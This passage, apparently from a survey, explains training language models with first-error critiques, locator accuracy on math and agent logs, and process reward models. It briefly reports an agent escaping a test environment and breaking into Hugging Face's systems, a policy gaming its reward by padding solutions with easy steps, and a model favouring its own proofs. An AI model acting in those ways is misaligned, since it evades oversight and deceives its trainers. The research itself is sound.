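#### Penalising the named steps

*CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to extract the step numbers from each critique and discards the words. A model with 70 or 72 billion parameters critiques the rollouts of a much smaller policy, with the correct answer for reference. It judges each step on its own, so a step doesn't count as wrong merely because it uses an earlier mistake. In the theatre solution, a good critique would name only step 6.

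The reward for token t is

R(t) = 2r − e(t),

where r is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and e(t) is 1 if the token belongs to a named step and 0 otherwise. A token in a correct solution gets 2, or 1 if it is in a named step. A token in a wrong solution gets 0 or −1. The method turns these rewards into advantages as GRPO does, except that it takes the average and standard deviation over all tokens in the group.

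Suppose two of eight rollouts solve the theatre problem, every solution has ten steps of equal length, and the critiques name one step in each failure. The average reward is 0.425 and the standard deviation is about 0.95. Tokens in the correct solutions get an advantage of +1.67, those in the named steps get −1.51, and those in the other steps of the failures get −0.45. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in the failures −0.58, so CAPO penalises sound steps slightly less and the faulty step much more. If all eight rollouts fail, GRPO provides no learning signal, whereas CAPO gives −3 to the named steps and +0.33 to the rest.

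On four mathematics benchmarks, CAPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, to 34.8%, compared with 31.2% for GRPO. On three general reasoning benchmarks, the two methods had almost the same average, 40.8% for CAPO and 41.0% for GRPO. When Xie and colleagues increased the penalty from 1 to 5 on a smaller model, average accuracy over all benchmarks fell from 29.4% to 27.4%. The policy had learned to write long runs of easy, correct steps that didn't help it reach the answer.

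If a critique of the theatre solution names step 3 instead of step 6, the sound step 3 gets an advantage of −1.51, and step 6, the real error, gets the same mild penalty as its neighbours. False alarms can be much more damaging when the policy is doing well. If all eight rollouts are right and the critic wrongly names one step in one of them, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it gives that step an advantage of −8.9. Limiting such values or skipping the division would be sensible.

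Xie and colleagues reduce false alarms by sampling four critiques of each rollout. With a small Llama model, average accuracy was 18.8% when they penalised only the steps marked faulty in all four critiques, 16.4% when they penalised every step marked faulty in any of them, and 15.9% with GRPO. The choice of rule mattered less for the larger Qwen2.5-7B, where a majority vote did slightly better than either rule.

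#### Learning from a better-informed copy

*STEPS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses both the location and the type of each error. An annotator model marks short error spans in a wrong solution and gives each a label such as "arithmetic slip". A copy of the policy then acts as a teacher. It receives the problem and a private note giving the type of error in a sampled solution, but not its location. The teacher predicts the next token at each position in the policy's own solution, and the policy learns to match those predictions within the marked spans.

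At step 6 of the theatre solution, the policy has written "7 × 24 = 1" and is about to choose the next digit. The note may lead the teacher to put more probability on 6 and less on 5. If p(v) is the policy's probability for token v and q(v) is the teacher's, the method adds a penalty for the difference between them at each marked position:

D = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)).

This is the *reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence*. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same, and its effect on a token depends on how likely the policy already is to choose that token. Suppose only two digits are possible and the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 0.8. If the policy gives it 0.3, the upward push on that digit's score is 0.47. If the policy gives it only 0.01, the push is 0.06. *Forward* divergence swaps p and q, and its push in the second case would be 0.79. In the researchers'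 tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, reverse divergence still worked better on error spans. Forward divergence worked better on the key steps of correct solutions, which the method can use instead of error spans.

The marks cover at most a quarter of a solution. In the marked spans, the teacher's guidance at first replaces the GRPO update, then gives way to it by the 40th training step. With guidance on error spans, the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 60.2% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 57.7% for GRPO alone. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 80.1% with guidance on error spans and 78.8% with GRPO, but reached 81.5% with guidance on the key steps of correct solutions.

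If the annotator marks a sound step, that step temporarily loses its GRPO update and the policy copies the teacher there instead. This probably does limited harm, because the teacher is a copy of the same model and may well agree with a sound step. But the real error gets no targeted correction, and if the label is wrong, the teacher gets a warning about the wrong kind of mistake. The researchers didn't measure the effect of individual misplaced marks, but marks placed at random, or on steps that didn't matter, worked less well than marks on errors. When key steps in correct solutions were marked, a strong outside annotator's marks added 2.8 percentage points over GRPO, and the current policy's marks on its own work added 1.9, though the uncertainty range for the smaller gain includes zero.

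In earlier experiments, the researchers also gave the teacher free-form critiques, which worked less well than the marked spans with short labels and cost much more to produce. The researchers report no figures for this comparison, and the critiques came from models. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a longer explanation from an expert will train a better policy.

#### Retrying from the turning point

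In R3L, after a failed run, the policy writes a diagnosis that gives the cause, suggests improvements and identifies the turn where the run began to go wrong. It then restarts from that turn with the diagnosis as guidance. The training example joins the original prefix to the new ending but omits the diagnosis, so that the policy learns to take the better actions without it.

On the theatre solution, the policy would keep steps 1 to 5, read the advice to check 7 × 24, and rewrite the solution from step 6 onwards. The original and the retry share their first five steps, so comparing them gives no information about those steps. R3L therefore leaves those steps out of the update for both attempts and applies their advantages only from step 6 onwards. It also gives extra weight to successful attempts, and trains the policy separately on diagnoses and retries that led to a higher reward.

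The explanation is especially useful when no single action was wrong. In one ALFWorld run, an agent looking for a keychain never checked the armchair where it was, and for 25 steps went back over places it had already searched. The diagnosis sent it back to the start with advice to search systematically, which the agent could not have got from the step number alone. It then finished in eight steps.

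With a 7-billion-parameter model, R3L scored 0.757 on the simulated store WebShop, against 0.709 for GRPO. Critiques contribute more to its advantage on some tasks than on others. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, GRPO scored 0.720 and the full method 0.928, but a version without diagnoses or retries still reached 0.894. On grade-school mathematics, GRPO scored 0.474, the full method 0.721, and the version without diagnoses or retries 0.562, so removing them hurt much more. Removing only the rule that protects the prefix lowered the scores slightly, to 0.914 on ALFWorld and 0.706 on mathematics.

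Retries are much less likely to succeed when the critique names the wrong location. On WebShop, 51% of retries succeeded from the right turn and 14% from the wrong one. Shi and colleagues think the location causes this difference, although failures with an obvious turning point may also be easier to repair. The harm from a wrong location depends on whether it falls before or after the actual error. If the critique names step 3 of the theatre solution, the policy rewrites three sound steps but can still correct the product at step 6. If it names step 9, the wrong product stays in the prefix, where the update can't discourage it, and the retry succeeds only if the policy goes back to correct it. If the retry fails, the update may discourage sound new steps.

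An expert who can't decide between two steps should name the earlier one if the mark will set a restart point. Under a rule like CAPO's, naming the earlier step could penalise a sound step, so the expert needs to know how training will use the critique.

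## How well language models find the first error, and what that leaves to experts

All three of these training methods used a model to locate the error, so their results depend on how often models find the right step. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced Who&When in 2025, their best method named the exact decisive step in 14.2% of the logs. At the end of 2026, the best results are around 50% on the shorter logs and 34% on the longer ones. On logs of more than 100 steps, the best methods find the exact step a quarter to a third of the time. Models do better in mathematics, at least when they have a correct solution to compare with.

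### Three ways to score a locator

*Exact-step accuracy* is the share of trajectories in which the locator names the same step as the human label. A mark one step off counts as wrong, just like a mark fifty steps off.

*Accuracy within a tolerance* also counts near misses as correct, often up to five steps on either side. This measure is stricter for longer logs. In a nine-step log, a locator that always named the middle step would score 100%. In a 156-step log, the tolerance covers at most 11 steps, so a random guess would succeed about 7% of the time.

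Neither measure tests whether a locator leaves correct work alone. The *ProcessBench F1 score* does. Let a be the share of faulty solutions in which the locator names the exact first error, and c the share of correct solutions in which it reports no error. Then

F1 = 2ac / (a + c).

This is the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two numbers. If a is 60% and c is 90%, the score is 72%. A locator that always reports "no error" has a c of 100% but an a of 0%, so it scores zero.

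### Mathematics

Han and colleagues tested locators on problems with checkable answers before using them in Cliff. They took 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions by student models, and human experts marked the first mistake in each incorrect one. Three models judged all 100 solutions under the same instructions. In the first round, each judge solved the problem and used its own solution as a reference. In two further rounds, the researchers supplied a correct reference, then a deliberately wrong one. The table gives the number of right verdicts out of 100 and the mean distance, in sentences, between the model's mark and the human one. The paper doesn't name its strongest judge.

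| Judge | Verdicts: own reference | Correct reference | Wrong reference | Distance: own reference | Correct reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed leading model | 91 | 92 | 81 | 1.23 | 1.21 | 2.05 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88 | 91 | 60 | 3.00 | 3.30 | 4.70 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86 | 93 | 51 | 4.52 | 3.77 | 5.56 |

With its own reference, the leading model came within one sentence of the human mark 82% of the time, and Gemma did so 39% of the time. Some of the disagreement with the human marks may reflect real ambiguity about where a mistake begins, as Han and colleagues point out. The sample is also small, at 50 faulty solutions.

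A wrong reference made verdicts much less accurate, and Gemma's became no better than chance. Most of the added mistakes were probably rejections of correct solutions whose answers differed from the reference, though the paper describes the two kinds of mistake inconsistently. The harm may be smaller in ordinary use than in this test. When Qwen and Gemma wrote their own references, they got about a third of the problems wrong. If those wrong references had misled them as much as the supplied ones did, each would have given about 80 right verdicts, instead of 88 and 86. Cliff avoids the problem in training by ignoring a judge's marks whenever the judge's own solution fails a check against an answer key, so it works only when a key is available.

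Olympiad proofs usually have no single answer to check. In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models on the proofs in *Hard2Verify*. GPT-5 had the highest F1 score for finding the first error, at 69.7. The open-weight gpt-oss-120B scored 60.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 37.3, compared with 78.3 on *ProcessBench*. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the strongest current models probably do better.

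The weaker models failed because they accepted nearly every solution. Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 score of 2.5, although its average accuracy over correct and faulty solutions was 49%. These figures imply that it passed about 98% of the correct solutions and located the error in about 1% of the faulty ones. Many of the errors models miss are gaps in justification. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it only for a single input, and a 36-billion-parameter verifier accepted the step.

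The way a model is asked also affects the result. When Pandit and colleagues had the models label every step and took the first "incorrect" label as the model's answer, GPT-5 rose to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 62.8, but several weaker models got worse. Longer reasoning helped too, raising gpt-oss-120B's score on the related task of labelling every step from 61.5 at low reasoning effort to 74.6 at high effort. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick answers from the smaller model in the same family barely improved its score.

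### Agent logs

Locators are much less accurate on agent trajectories. The table compares the best exact-step accuracy from a single prompt with the exact-step accuracy of a more elaborate procedure. The first four rows come from Qi and colleagues, and the last comes from Zhang, Feng and colleagues.

| Logs | Average steps | Best single prompt | Elaborate procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, shorter logs | 9 | 46.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) | 48.4% (TRAJDEBUG) |
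| *TrajErrBench*, customer service | 29 | 52.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 52.8% (TRAJDEBUG) |
| Who&When, longer logs | 52 | 27.6% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 22.4% (TRAJDEBUG) |
| *TrajErrBench*, coding | 120 | 17.4% (three models) | 24.4% (TRAJDEBUG) |
| *LongRCA Bench*, 200-run subset | about 160 | 17.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 31.5% (RCTA with Kimi K3) |

TRAJDEBUG, the procedure that Qi and colleagues propose, first lists local errors. It accepts an error only if it can quote both the agent's wrong commitment and the instruction or earlier result that contradicts it. It then checks whether the agent repaired each error, and drops those that left no trace in the outcome and used up no more than half of the run. A model chooses the decisive error from those that remain. The procedure keeps nearby steps in full and summarises distant ones. When the researchers cut off long logs instead, accuracy on the customer-service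 runs fell from 52.8% to 20%. The advantage is less certain on coding runs, where the difference between 24.4% and 17.4% is six runs out of 86.

RCTA, from Zhang, Feng and colleagues, uses summaries to pick out suspicious steps, then retrieves their original text. If another agent gave an instruction before a suspicious step, RCTA retrieves that too and checks whether the error was already in it. On all 1,140 runs, using the inexpensive model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it found the exact step in 24.1% and came within five steps in 37.4%. The best of five older procedures found the exact step in 13.2%. FALAT, the search from broad summaries to single steps, found it in 2.8%, so a method that works on short logs may not work on long ones.

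People also find these logs difficult. Two annotators who independently marked the same *LongRCA Bench* run chose the same step 40% of the time. On the customer-service runs, where people nearly always agreed, models still missed almost half the errors.

Accuracy generally falls as logs get longer. In tests by Qi and colleagues, the methods they compared with TRAJDEBUG scored 35% to 50% on the shortest logs and below 15% on the longest, while TRAJDEBUG stayed above 20%. The decline isn't steady. On *LongRCA Bench*, RCTA was most accurate on the shortest fifth or so of the runs, but its accuracy rose from 18.6% on the second-longest group to 23.6% on the longest. Longer logs also tend to come from different tasks, so nobody knows how much of the decline is due to length alone.

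For some purposes, a rough location of the first error is enough. Qi and colleagues turned diagnoses of failed runs into advice for a second attempt. Diagnoses from TRAJDEBUG raised average success over three sets of tasks from 78.1% to 88.9%, but a diagnosis from one plain prompt raised it almost as much, to 87.3%. A training rule that rewards every step before the marked error needs a more accurate location.

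Research agents raise a further difficulty because their logs contain many harmless failed searches and tentative guesses. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, introduced TELBench, a set of 1,000 research-agent runs. They divide each run into about 12 *spans*, stretches of work with a single local aim such as checking a source. A span counts as an error if the agent commits to an unsupported or false claim there, or relies on one it made earlier. Their procedure, DRIFT, lists the agent's claims and records where each one first affects later work. It then searches the log for supporting evidence and traces which spans depend on unsupported claims. DRIFT improved first-error accuracy by up to 30 percentage points over the alternatives.

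### Repeated passes that may only move the mark earlier

A model given a long log often settles on the first plausible explanation and leaves much of the log unread. Human investigators need several readings too. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators went through more than 70,000 messages and files, and on each pass they found evidence they had missed before.

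Their method, Continual Search, asks a model for an answer four times in one session. For a TELBench log, which they store as a separate file for each span, it works as follows:

1. The model reads the log and names the first harmful span.
2. It hears that this answer is untested, rereads the log from the start, derives an answer again and keeps whichever has better evidence.
3. It gets a list of the spans it hasn't opened and has to open them all. It may now change its answer only to an earlier cause, and only with an exact quotation as support.
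4. It opens anything still unread and gives a final answer under the same rule.

The rule on changes counters the common mistake of blaming a late, visible consequence instead of its source. It also keeps the model from changing its answer just to seem responsive. But it lets the model move its mark only to an earlier step, so if the model moved its mark in the sales log from step 15 to the repaired error at step 4, it couldn't move back.

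On 33 TELBench runs, the extra passes raised first-error accuracy from 18.2% to 24.2% for GPT-5.5 and from 9.1% to 15.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. Each gain is only two runs, so these results are weak evidence on their own. Accuracy also started very low, since a random choice among 12 spans would be right about 8% of the time. Better evidence comes from 50 failed runs with a median of 286,000 tokens, where the task was to name the kind of failure instead of its location. The extra passes raised Opus 4.8's score from 0.471 to 0.608 on a scale from 0 to 1, while simply telling it to reconsider raised the score only to 0.479. For GPT-5.5, telling it to reconsider worked just as well as the extra passes.

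The extra passes lowered accuracy on short logs. GPT-5.5 found the decisive step in 51.6% of the shorter Who&When logs on the first attempt, with the right answer to the task in its prompt, and in 43.7% after four passes. Raj and colleagues think that a model that has already read the whole log treats further questions as pressure to change its answer. The one-way rule may contribute, because the model can't undo a move that went too far back.

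### SOAP

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOAP, which uses a language model's internal activity to find the error, whereas the locators above all reason in words. SOAP needs a collection of failed runs but no labels showing where they went wrong. The idea is that most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so a step that differs from the usual pattern is suspect.

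An open-weight model first reads the task and the log up to step t. SOAP averages the model's internal activations over the words of that step, which gives a vector v(t). It does the same for every step in the collection and stacks the vectors into a matrix. A standard technique, *singular value decomposition*, then finds the directions along which these vectors are largest. SOAP selects a band C of neighbouring directions and calculates how strongly a step points along them:

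q(t) = the average, over the directions u in C, of (v(t) · u)².

Decisive errors tend to have a lower q than ordinary steps, so the suspicion score is S(t) = 1/q(t), with a tiny constant added to q to avoid division by zero.

These scores often peak too late, because an agent that has made a mistake goes on to produce strange steps such as failed retries. SOAP corrects for this with the model's *attention*, the weights that determine how much each word draws on earlier words. Let w(i,t) be the share of step t's attention to earlier steps that goes to step i. The correction for step i is the average suspicion of the later steps that draw on it, weighted by how much they do so:

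B(i) = Σ w(i,t) S(t) / Σ w(i,t), summed over all t > i.

SOAP marks the step with the highest final score, S(i) + γB(i), where γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose step 15 in the sales log scores 2.0 and the rejected answer at step 30 scores 2.4. If step 30 is the only later step that draws on step 15 and γ is 0.6, step 15's total rises to 2.0 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 3.44. Nothing comes after step 30, so its total stays at 2.4.

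With the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the exact step in 47.6% of the shorter Who&When logs and 34.5% of the longer ones, compared with 17.5% and 11.5% when the researchers simply asked the model to find it. Most of the gain came from the suspicion scores, which reached 39.2% and 33.3% on their own. SOAP takes less than a second per log. For the shorter logs, a dozen failed runs were almost enough to build the reference.

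Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues still used labelled runs, a fifth of each dataset, to choose SOAP's band, γ and other settings, and some poor choices made the results worse than with no correction. The test sets were also small, with about 29 of the longer logs in each. SOAP only ranks steps and gives no reasons that an expert could check, so it may be most useful for suggesting a few steps for someone to read first.

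### Checking model marks

With accuracies like these, a team that trains on model marks needs to know how accurate its own locator is on its own trajectories, which an expert can measure by marking a random sample. If the locator matches the expert on 70 trajectories out of 100, its true rate of agreement is probably between 60% and 78%. At the 27 minutes per log that Who&When required, marking 100 trajectories takes 45 hours. The expert should mark each trajectory before seeing the model's choice. The sample should also include trajectories in which the locator found no error, because a model like Llama 3.3 70B, which reports few errors, would look harmless if the expert checked only those.

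Experts can also settle disagreements between locators. Majority voting is a poor substitute. Raj and colleagues combined four independent answers from Opus 4.8 on a benchmark that scores the types of error a model reports, and got 0.430, below the 0.482 from a single answer. A panel of four different models did no better. Disagreement may be more useful for choosing which trajectories a person should read. Suppose two locators are each right 60% of the time, make independent mistakes and never choose the same wrong step. They agree only when both are right, which is 36% of trajectories, so an expert needs to read only the other 64%.

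Model suggestions don't necessarily make expert review quick. For TELBench, two models from different families proposed errors in each of 2,790 runs, and two experts checked the proposals against the full log. The project's seven experts spent over 300 hours each, or at least 45 minutes of expert time per run. That is more than Who&When took, though TELBench's experts labelled every harmful span, not just the first.

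For hard problems without an answer key, an expert may help more by checking a reference solution than by marking trajectories. All three of Cliff's judges did better with a correct reference than with a wrong one, and one verified solution could improve the marks on every rollout for the same problem. This approach suits mathematics better than open-ended agent work, where a good run may look nothing like the reference.

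### Choosing what experts read

Random samples are good for measuring a locator but inefficient for training a reward model, because many trajectories contain only errors the model already detects. Lightman and colleagues therefore mostly gave their labelers *convincing wrong answers*, solutions that the current reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer. The model must have scored at least one step in each of these incorrectly, so human labeling is sure to correct it somewhere.

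To measure the benefit, they had a small reward model score 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions they selected for training, 80% were the highest-rated ones with wrong answers, and the other 20% were the highest-rated of the rest, right or wrong. They estimated that this made labels about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random. The labels came from their largest reward model, so the benefit with human labels could differ. They also tried retraining the selecting model as new labels arrived, but the process became unstable and they couldn't find out why.

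This selection rule needs an answer key. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) describes ActPRM, which needs none because it selects trajectories by uncertainty. The reward model in training has several output heads that judge each step separately. If the heads disagree or their judgement is close to even, ActPRM sends the trajectory to a stronger model for labelling. It matched ordinary training with half the labels. An expert could replace the stronger model, but experts often disagree on the uncertain cases too, so each label might take longer and be less reliable.

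### Errors that the locator and the policy share

Both selection rules can miss an error that the locator and the policy share. Suppose the policy wrongly treats every amount in a sales file as euros, and the locator, perhaps a version of the same model, marks that step as correct with high confidence. Selection by uncertainty then passes over the run. A second locator with similar training may also mark the step as correct. If nobody has the right total, the run isn't marked as a failure either, and training would reward the error.

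It is hard to tell how common such errors are. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the faulty steps in its own proofs than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini may be worse at finding its own mistakes, or those mistakes may just have been subtle, since GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's proofs. The evidence that Gemini favoured its own work is clearer, as it accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own proofs but 85.1% of those in GPT-5's.

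Using a locator from another developer probably helps, but only an independent reviewer can show how many shared errors remain. The reviewer has to read randomly chosen trajectories, including those that every model passed, without seeing the models' marks or summaries. If 2% of trajectories contain a shared error, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one, though the expert could still miss it. Reading that sample at 27 minutes per trajectory takes about 68 hours.

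## Training a reward model on first-error marks

Experts can read only a small share of the trajectories a policy generates during training. Developers can train a process reward model (PRM) on the experts' marks and use it to score the rest. In the main test by Lightman and colleagues, a PRM trained on 75,000 labelled solutions scored 930,000 new ones, 1,860 for each of 500 problems.

### From one mark to many labels

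A PRM learns from labelled steps, so each mark has to be converted into a set of step labels. The table shows the labels for the theatre solution after an expert writes "6". An ORM's labels depend only on the final answer, so they are the same for every step.

| Steps | ORM | PRM, labelled to the end | PRM, stopped at the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | incorrect | correct | correct |
| 6 | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
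| 7–10 | incorrect | incorrect | no label |

Uesato and colleagues labelled every step to the end, marking a step "incorrect" if the steps so far contained a mistake. That label is true of step 8 even though its sum is right. Lightman and colleagues had their labelers judge each step by itself. By that standard step 8 is correct, and stopping at the error avoids falsely labelling it "incorrect".

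After each step t, the PRM outputs p(t), its probability that the label is "correct". Training reduces the *cross-entropy loss*, which adds −log p(t) for each step labelled correct and −log(1 − p(t)) for each step labelled incorrect. Labelling the theatre solution to the end gives

L = −[log p(1) + … + log p(5)] − [log(1 − p(6)) + … + log(1 − p(10))],

and stopping at the error gives

L = −[log p(1) + … + log p(5)] − log(1 − p(6)).

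Suppose the PRM initially gives every step a 0.9 probability of being correct. With natural logarithms, the first loss is 12.0 and the second is 2.8. Steps 7 to 10 account for 9.2 of the 12.0, so most of the first loss comes from steps that the expert may never have read.

Labelling to the end can also multiply the effect of a misplaced mark. If the first error is at step 6 but the expert marks step 3, steps 3, 4 and 5 all get a false "incorrect" label, whereas stopping at the mark produces only one false label. But a PRM trained only up to the first error isn't trained to score the steps after it. This does little harm if a low score at step 6 is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

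### One score for a whole solution

Choosing among several solutions with a PRM requires combining each solution's step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them. If p(t) is the probability that step t is right given that the earlier steps are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is right. Another option is to take the lowest step score. With the labels that Uesato and colleagues used, p(t) is instead the probability that every step through t is right, so the last score could be used alone.

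Multiplying step scores penalises long solutions. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, while fifty give 0.36. If one of the ten steps drops to 0.5, the short solution still scores 0.42 and ranks above the long one, although the long one has no doubtful step. Taking the minimum step score would rank the long solution higher, by 0.98 to 0.5.

Lightman and colleagues found little difference between scoring a solution by the product of its step scores and by their minimum. Their labelers could also mark a step as neutral, for example if it was valid but a poor suggestion. When neutral steps counted as correct, choosing the solution with the highest product gave a right answer for 78.2% of problems, and choosing by the minimum did so for 77.6%. When neutral steps counted as incorrect, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%.

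### The two founding experiments

Uesato and colleagues were the first to compare PRMs and ORMs in reinforcement learning, on grade-school arithmetic. They used *expert iteration*, in which a policy generates many candidates, a reward model selects the best, and the policy learns to imitate it. With the ORM, the policy wrote 96 full solutions to each problem and the ORM chose one. With the PRM, the policy wrote 96 candidates for the next step, the PRM chose one, and the policy continued from there.

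Training with the PRM and training with the ORM gave almost the same results. Among solutions with correct answers, 3.8% contained a reasoning error after training with the PRM and 3.4% after training with the ORM. People checked 200 such solutions per model, so the gap is less than one solution. Disagreement between raters makes a much larger difference. The PRM figure is 0.5% if both raters had to find a mistake and 7.1% if only one did. The rates of wrong final answers were also close, at 12.9% with the PRM and 12.7% with the ORM.

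This was not a clean test of marks against outcomes. The 1,560 marked solutions were too few to train a PRM from scratch, so the researchers started from the trained ORM and adjusted it with the marks. Both policies had also learned from human-written worked solutions before reinforcement learning, and the reward model selected single steps in one run and full solutions in the other. A fairer comparison uses each reward model to choose among solutions by the same policy. The PRM's choices had 3.5% reasoning errors and 14.1% wrong answers, against 4.4% and 14.8% for the ORM. This difference is still small, which fits the ORM's tendency to check steps, since its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77%.

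Lightman and colleagues moved to harder mathematics, started from GPT-4 and collected far more labels. They didn't train a policy and measured only how well each reward model chose among many solutions. The PRM beat the ORM by a margin that grew with the number of solutions. The researchers also tested the models on recent exams that they could not have seen, with 100 solutions per question. AP exams are advanced American high-school exams, and AMC exams are mathematics competitions. *Majority vote* means choosing the most common answer without a reward model.

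| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, so part of the PRM's lead reflects the ORM's poor performance. The two models also had very different training sets. The PRM's consisted mostly of convincing wrong-answer solutions chosen for labelling, while the ORM's was about ten times as large and consisted of random solutions. Each model was the researchers' best attempt with its kind of feedback, so the gap between the PRM's 72.9% and the ORM's 63.8% reflects differences between two whole systems, not just the feedback.

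"Let's Verify Step by Step" trained small reward models on identical solutions and changed only the labels. A large process reward model (PRM) supplied the labels in place of people. In one version, it labelled each step up to the first it considered wrong, and in another it only passed or failed the whole solution. A third version used the answer key. The reward models trained on step labels performed best at every size of training set, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Those trained on the large PRM's pass/fail labels came second because, unlike the answer key, the PRM could fail a solution that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. This is good evidence that locating the error provides useful training information beyond a pass/fail label, at least when a model trained on human marks locates it.

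Lightman and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier study to scale. In their data, a small number of step labels gave results similar to those from a large number of outcome labels, and with more step labels the results were better than with outcome labels. The difficulty of the problems probably contributes too, because an ORM learns little from one more failure when nearly every solution fails.

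### When the reasoning corrects itself

Both studies used models that rarely went back over their work. Newer reasoning models often notice a mistake and fix it, which undermines the assumption that everything after the first error is wrong. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three existing PRMs on two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one without mistakes and one with mistakes that the model later corrected. The best PRM accepted 98% of the first set and 88% of the second, while the worst accepted 79% and 27%.

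They propose two rules for labelling the steps after an error:

- *Error propagation*: a step that builds on an earlier error, without correcting it or starting a new approach, is incorrect.
- *Error cessation*: a step that corrects the error, or starts a new approach that is free of errors, is correct.

In the sales log, steps 4 to 8 would be incorrect, steps 9 to 14 correct, and steps from 15 onwards incorrect. The rules still don't cover a step like the theatre's step 8, which neither builds on the error nor corrects it.

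OpenAI's o1 model, not people, applied these rules to produce 1.7 million training examples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM) was tested on MATH500, a set of competition math problems. Given 64 solutions to each problem, it chose one with the right answer for 81.6% of problems, compared with 77.8% for the next best PRM. It also had the highest F1 score for judging single steps, 82.8 compared with 76.8.

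Most of this advantage may not come from the labels after the first error, since the competing PRMs were trained on different and mostly shorter solutions. Yang, He and colleagues isolated the effect of these labels by retraining their PRM on the same solutions with everything after the first error removed. Its MATH500 score fell from 79.2% to 78.0%. When they added new solutions until the number of labels matched the original, the score returned to 79.2%. On the 30-problem AIME 2024 competition, the PRM with the later labels stayed ahead by two problems, which is weak evidence that those labels help.

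So labels after the first error seem to be worth about as much as labels on fresh solutions. For a team that pays experts, the choice depends on which labels cost less. An expert who has already understood the problem and found the error may judge the remaining steps quickly, but would have to start again on a new problem.

It may also be possible to model recovery without asking anyone to label it. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, train a PRM that predicts two numbers for every step: the probability a(t) that the step breaks sound work, and the probability b(t) that it repairs unsound work. If g(t) is the probability that the work is sound after step t, then

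g(t) = g(t − 1) × (1 − a(t)) + (1 − g(t − 1)) × b(t).

Suppose the work is sound with probability 0.95 before step 6, and step 6 has a break probability of 0.9 and a repair probability of 0. The probability that the work is sound falls to 0.095. If the model corrects the product two steps later, with a repair probability of 0.8, the probability that the work is sound rises to about 0.82.

The loss for steps up to the first error comes from human marks. For solutions without step labels, the loss depends only on whether g at the last step matches the final result. Because that value depends on every earlier break and repair, the final result also trains the predictions for earlier steps. Fixing the repair probability at zero lowered accuracy after reinforcement learning from 65.4% to 63.2%.

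### Human marks against automatic labels

Many automatic labels come from sampled continuations, as in OmegaPRM. A step counts as correct if a model can still reach the right answer from it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared such labels with the human labels in PRM800K. The two sets agreed only 61% to 67% of the time across the seven models used for sampling. Larger general-purpose models did no better than small mathematical ones. One reason is again that a model can repair a faulty step.

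The researchers used a second model to discard continuations that explicitly corrected the step being tested, which raised the match to between 67% and 71%. They then replaced labels that strongly conflicted with the PRM's predictions with those predictions, and retrained the PRM several times. Its F1 score on *ProcessBench* was 30.4 with the raw labels, 44.3 after the filtering and 57.4 after the retraining.

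Asking a strong model to judge the steps directly works better. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times without an answer key, then took a majority vote on every step. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled, the vote matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. A PRM trained on these votes scored 67.5 on *ProcessBench*. A PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K scored 56.5, but that PRM had half as many parameters, so the difference can't be attributed to the labels.

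Yang, He and colleagues come closer to a like-for-like test, because they trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on three datasets and had each version choose among 64 solutions:

| Source of the labels | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 50.2% | 23.3% |
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 45.5% | 20.0% |
| o1, with the two rules above | 53.6% | 33.3% |

With 7-billion-parameter models, though, sampled continuations did better than the human labels (75.8% against 71.2% on MATH500). The solutions also differed, not just the labels. PRM800K contains short solutions that GPT-4 wrote in 2023, while the test used long, self-correcting ones like those that o1 had labelled. The human labels may have done worse because they are older.

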